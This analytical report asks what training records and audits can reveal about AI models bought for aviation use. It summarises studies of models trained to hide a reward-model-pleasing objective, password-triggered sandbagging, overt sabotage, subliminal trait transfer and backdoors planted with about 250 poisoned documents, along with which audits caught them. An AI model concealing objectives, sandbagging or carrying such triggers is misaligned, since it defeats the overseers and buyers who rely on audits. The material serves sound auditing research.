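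*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private report expressed less certainty than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is below two, as the public report had stated, but METR suggested that readers would have learned more if the figure had been described as roughly two.

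A component buyer could face the same problem. A supplier could truthfully report that a model's error rate is below 2% when the measured rate is 1.97%, but a buyer whose limit is 2% would want to know how small the margin is.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's judgement that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

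Even with full access, METR could make only a rough estimate. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Much of the published support comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores and gives a factor of 1.9. Reasonable changes to the analysis move this anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4.

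Readers cannot check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to indicate where redactions mattered.

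Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, writes that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

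*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

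Anthropic has not always withheld so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Outsiders can also find weaknesses by examining the reasoning in a public document. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and questions METR considered too weak to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

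Like an ISO 26262 assessor, METR saw documents that customers do not see. But Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR could not delay a release. An aviation authority can refuse approval until it has the evidence it needs, and it can read confidential data without publishing them. The redactions would therefore matter less in certification, provided the authority could see what METR saw.

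The review also covered the speed of Anthropic's research, and METR did not ask to test the unreleased models. The review shows that an outsider with access to the records can reveal what a supplier omits from its account of its own process. It provides no evidence that good training records predict how reliably a model will diagnose a hydraulic fault.

### Estimating training compute from outside

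Analysts without such access sometimes try to estimate what a developer has not disclosed. A common example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An analyst might estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the training uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An analyst who assumes 40,000 chips and 90 days will get a total three times as large, although neither assumption looks unreasonable from outside.

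Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the estimates are usually too high, averaging several of them will not remove the error.

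Compute should be one of the easier facts to reconstruct, because it is a single number limited by the supply of chips and electricity. An analyst has much less evidence for estimating how many training runs the developer abandoned or how carefully people checked the labels. The attempts to reconstruct a microprocessor's design failed for a similar reason. Kaplan's correction is also a developer's statement about its own process, so outsiders largely have to trust it. The AI Office can request the compute figure under Annex XI, but Annex XII gives the airline no such right.

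### Chip revisions and hosted models

A company that buys a microcontroller can at least tell which version it has. The circuits do not change after production, and NXP publishes a separate errata list for each version of the MPC5744P. If the maker changes the design, the applicant should catch the change notice through its component management process, and engineers can compare the new chip with samples of the old one.

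A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Developers often let customers "pin" a version, so requests go to the same named model until the developer withdraws it. A customer who uses a general name such as "latest" may get new weights automatically. Pinning prevents this, but the answers also depend on the safety classifiers, any standing instructions the developer adds, and the software and processors that run the model.

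The classifiers can substantially affect the performance of Fable 5, which Anthropic released before version 5.1. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. Anthropic reports in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in areas where the classifiers trigger. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biological questions that trigger this switch sometimes comically broad.

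Suppose the airline pins Fable 5 and tests it on 2,000 maintenance questions. A question about treating skin exposed to hydraulic fluid passes the classifier and gets a good answer. If Anthropic later makes the classifier stricter, the same question may go to Opus 4.8, which the airline has never tested. The assistant would then have changed even though the weights of Fable 5 had not. The developer also took eleven months to notice the classifier gap disclosed in the August risk report, so a customer could hardly have expected to be told about it promptly.

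The airline could check for unannounced changes to the assistant by running the same 1,000 questions every night. If the assistant normally gets 2% wrong, it will make about 20 errors. A rise to 4% would produce about 40, far outside the normal variation. But if the error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the airline would expect two errors instead of one and could not tell this from chance. A reliable change notice would therefore help most with small changes, which the nightly test cannot reveal.

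A hosted model's retirement is harder to manage than a chip's. When a chip maker ends production, it usually announces a last order date, and the avionics company can buy enough parts for years of repairs. The airline cannot stockpile a hosted model, and loses access when the developer switches it off. Access can also end without warning. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to both models on 12 June 2026.

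New versions also come out often. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. At that pace there would be about five versions a year, while an aircraft may stay in service for decades. The airline does not have to adopt each one, but it can use an old version only as long as the developer keeps it running.

A company that obtains the weights as a file avoids most of these problems. It can store the file, compute a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it, and run the same software for as long as suitable processors remain available. The model is then about as stable as a chip revision, although the company has to provide its own safeguards and find out about newly discovered faults. A company that must use a hosted model would need a contract that fixes the whole service, including the classifiers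 and standing instructions, and guarantees enough notice to repeat its tests before any change takes effect.

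## What access to the training record reveals about a model

A buyer negotiating access to a developer's training record would want to know what it reveals that tests of the model would miss. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to find out what was wrong with the model.

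### A model with a concealed objective

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers build a reward model to imitate human judgement, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model is flawed, the language model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of giving better answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers prepared the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. That paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences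 and hide that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences they had left out of this training, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. A tester who asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate will notice that it's odd, but can't tell from the recipe that the aim behind it might also lead the model to keep a sick user away from a doctor.

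Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing methods. The successful teams searched the training data, analysed the model's internal activity and provoked it into behaving in revealing ways. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

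This is the most direct evidence that a training record can reveal something that conversation with the model does not, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be the one with restricted access. The other teams had both the weights and the data, so the result cannot show which mattered more.

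The experiment also made the training record more revealing than it would be for a real fault. The researchers created the fault using documents that described it, and those documents were in the training data. If a runway detector misses wet runways because of poor labels, its training data will not include a description of that weakness.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat the same auditing game without remembering the answer from earlier rounds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an agent that investigated the same model using chat, data analysis and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. The agent found the objective in only 13% of runs and tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

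Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were the most important methods. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may look better than they would on an unfamiliar model.

The internal inspection relied on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the numbers inside a running model into recognisable concepts. Researchers have to train this tool on text they choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents succeeded when that text included the invented Oxford documents and failed when it did not. The tool may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way to search the training data.

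The same team repeated the audit in 2026 with a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the tool's output described this as an example of a known reward-model bias.

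With this tool, agents could find the objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Inspecting the weights might therefore replace the training record for a buyer who has them. A customer of a hosted model could not build such a tool, because the researchers made it from the audited model itself. The tool also had to read the right part of the network. Output from a version that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the general idea behind them.

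Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with the full record assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there, while those with only the early data searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. A large record helps only if the auditor knows roughly where to look and what to look for.

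### Audits without the training data

An auditor who lacks the training data may still find a fault, but the chances depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

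An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another model that writes many text openings for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
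| Conversation, plus another model that writes many half-finished answers for it to complete | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to its internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made results worse because it led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. A newer agent would probably do better with all the tools.

Success also varied with the training method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, but that tool gave almost no benefit on the hardest.

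These rates affect how much a clean audit should reassure a buyer. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault, and the auditor never raises false alarms. If the audit catches 87% of faults, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If it catches 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. The buyer needs to know how the supplier trained the model to judge which catch rate is closer to the truth, so a training record can be useful even when the auditor finds no fault.

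False alarms are a separate problem from missed faults, because an auditor who flags every model will miss none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game that tested for both. One team built models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability, unless the user supplied a password. The team also included ordinary models as decoys. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models could not identify the sandbagging ones.

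Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal themselves, and cleared two harmless ones. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, comparing the two can narrow the search. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two methods. One isolates the dominant pattern in the changes to the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between what the two versions would write next. An avionics company that has fine-tuned a purchased vision model has both versions and could adapt the idea to examine its own fine-tuning. To examine the supplier's training the same way, it would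 need earlier versions from the supplier's training record.

### What the record would have to contain

A training record also has to help explain accidental faults, not only those planted for experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the development of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated small, misleading cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

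A buyer with only the weights could have seen the odd answers and perhaps guessed the cause, but would have needed the faulty training examples to confirm it. A summary statement that the developer had filtered the data and removed duplicates, like the one in Anthropic's system card, would not have helped.

#### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading every line of the training data may not reveal what a model learned from it if another model wrote the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data never mention cats, yet the student sometimes picks up the obsession and brings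 up cats in conversation.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later showed it in a small Gemma model from Google. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also found that a teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out suspicious values.

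A training record could therefore list all the numbers and still omit the cause of the student's behaviour. It would also have to name the teacher, its version and the instructions it received. If the teacher had learned from another model, the record would have to cover that model too.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a buyer would need to know the fine-tuning method as well as the source of the data. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This gap in the training record has also made the effect harder to explain.

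#### A few hundred corrupted documents

Data from the public internet raise a different problem because anyone can put text there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

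"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

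The number of corrupted documents also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In a separate experiment, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The main experiments tested only a harmless behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't establish how many documents would affect a much larger model or produce a more complicated fault.

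For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A supplier could truthfully state that more than 99.999% of its documents were clean, but that would not protect against the corrupted ones. Sampling would not help much either. The training set held about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the corrupted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the others were about as long, there were about 155 million documents in total. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

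The full data set is still useful once someone has a clue about what to search for. If an engineer notices that the model produces gibberish after a certain phrase, a computer can find every document that contains the phrase. But the buyer's own test questions are unlikely to include it, so the buyer may never get that clue. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

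### How far internal inspection has come

If researchers could fully explain how a model's weights produce its answers, a buyer could examine the model as an engineer examines a circuit, and the training record would matter much less. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, long made such an explanation its main aim, but it proved difficult to achieve. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

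Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving particular problems and measuring progress on them. The avionics industry made much the same move when it gave up reconstructing microprocessors and began to surround them with monitors.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also uses them to investigate incidents, often to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

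Lindsey considers this work more urgent because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An airline that uses a hosted model may be able to read the reasoning the developer shows it, but cannot inspect the model's internal activity. The airline may therefore be able to learn less about the model over time, even as the developer learns more.

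The current tools also have practical limits. The natural language autoencoder sometimes invents details; for example, it may name a king whom a text about a royal dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and confirm important findings by other methods. Anyone who did this for a safety case would have to state how often a recurring theme is wrong.

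The computation required is another obstacle. The main stage of training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. The tool writes about 500 tokens to describe the activity at a single token, which makes it impractical to analyse every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An aircraft maintenance manual is far longer, so the airline would have to choose which passages to examine.

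### Olmo, a model with a published training record

Few developers publish enough for a buyer to try any of this with the original training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, does so for its Olmo language models. Olmo 3 is available with 7 or 32 billion parameters. A member of the team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the models come with their full training data, code, training logs and a detailed technical report. Ai2 also releases checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that a user could retrain the models completely from these materials.

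Ai2 has since released Olmo 3.1 and, in March 2026, Olmo Hybrid. Olmo Hybrid is a fully open model with 7 billion parameters that combines two kinds of network to use data and computing power more efficiently.

Suppose the airline from the previous section builds its troubleshooting assistant on Olmo 3. It can do several things that it could not do with Claude or GPT:

- It can search the training data for its own test questions and remove any that the model has already seen.
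- It can read the training logs, which could supply much of what EASA's objective LM-05 asks for.
- If the model confuses two hydraulic valves, it can test earlier checkpoints to find out when the confusion began, and then look at the data from that stage.
- It can trace an answer to similar text in the training data with a tool called OlmoTrace, which Data Phoenix describes in *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*.

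OlmoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match with an outdated manual would be a useful clue, but it would not prove that the manual caused the answer, since thousands of other documents may have influenced the same weights. A wrong answer also might not match any document.

The airline could also retrain the model several times for the analysis in LM-11. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. On the chips from the earlier compute example, this would take about 175,000 chip-hours, or about a week on 1,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, one run would cost about $350,000 and five runs about $1.75 million. A large aerospace company could afford that, but retraining the model in the earlier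 example, which took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would cost about 160 times as much per run.

The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* describes every training step, checkpoint and data set as open for inspection. Even so, much remains unknown. The data set shows which web pages Ai2 used, but not who wrote them or why. If another company's model produced some of the examples, the published record doesn't cover how that model was trained. And nobody has read all the text, so it could contain a few hundred corrupted documents with a trigger that no one has tried.

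The record also contains no requirement that Olmo diagnose aircraft faults correctly, because Ai2 did not train it for that purpose. The airline would have to write its own requirements and test the model against them, as it would with any other model. It might also have to accept a weaker model, since Wolfe finds that Olmo 3 performs worse than the leading closed models.

### Showing that a record is true

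All of this assumes that the developer trained the model on the published data. A developer could publish a cleaned data set and train on another, or lose track of which version went into which model. Several methods can tie a record to a model, though they prove different things.

#### Signed models

A developer can sign a model's weights the way a software company signs an update. A program computes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single bit. The developer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can fingerprint in less than a minute.

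The signature shows that the file came from the key holder and has not changed since it was signed. It does not show how the developer trained the model, and a developer can sign a badly flawed model. It is also of little use to customers of a hosted model, who never receive the file and have to trust the developer to run the signed weights.

The same technique can protect the training record. If the developer publishes a signed fingerprint of the data set before training starts, it cannot later substitute a cleaner version without anyone noticing. If that fingerprint combines the fingerprints of all the documents, the developer can later show an auditor a single document and prove that it was in the set without revealing the others.

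#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it might name the starting model, the data sets, any models that generated data, the software and the licences, with a version and fingerprint for each. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for machine-learning models and data sets.

The list takes little work to produce if the developer has kept good records, and it would be most useful after someone discovers a fault. If a data set turned out to contain corrupted documents, a buyer could check within minutes whether its model was trained on that version, much as an avionics company checks whether an erratum applies to its revision of a chip. But the list is only the supplier's declaration, and a signature proves who made it but not that it is complete. Completeness matters because the omitted item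 might be the teacher model, whose traits can pass to the buyer's model through subliminal learning.

#### Proofs of training data

Stronger evidence would show that the declared data and code produce the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to do this. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A checker picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

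Suppose the developer divides the training into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 20 of them. A checker who repeats 100 intervals has about an 88% chance of including at least one falsified interval. The check costs a tenth of the original training, or about $35,000 for the model in the Olmo example. The developer also has to store 1,000 checkpoints. If each holds three 32-bit numbers per parameter, so that training can resume exactly, the checkpoints take up 84 terabytes.

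Repeating a training run honestly will rarely reproduce the original result exactly, because chips running in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The checker has to allow a small margin of error, and a developer might be able to hide a few altered documents within it. The checker also needs access to the data, which most developers regard as a trade secret. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm the calculation without revealing the data, but they still require far too much computation to be practical for training large models.

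Even a perfect proof would show only that the training took place as recorded. If the declared data set included the 250 corrupted documents, the proof would confirm that the developer had used them without revealing that they were corrupted.

#### Outside audits

Calculation cannot verify some parts of a training record, such as whether people checked the labels carefully or whether the developer left an embarrassing test out of its report. An outside auditor can interview the staff, compare the report with internal messages and look for unreported experiments. Such an audit is the closest counterpart to process assurance under DO-254, and it can cover hosted models and confidential data.

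Reviewing the training record also takes the most skilled labour. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic covered only the speed of the company's research, not the origin of a whole training set. Unless fingerprints of the training files already exist, the auditor has to rely on the developer to hand over the right files. With signed fingerprints made at the time of training, the auditor could check the files independently and use the interviews to ask about decisions not recorded in any file.
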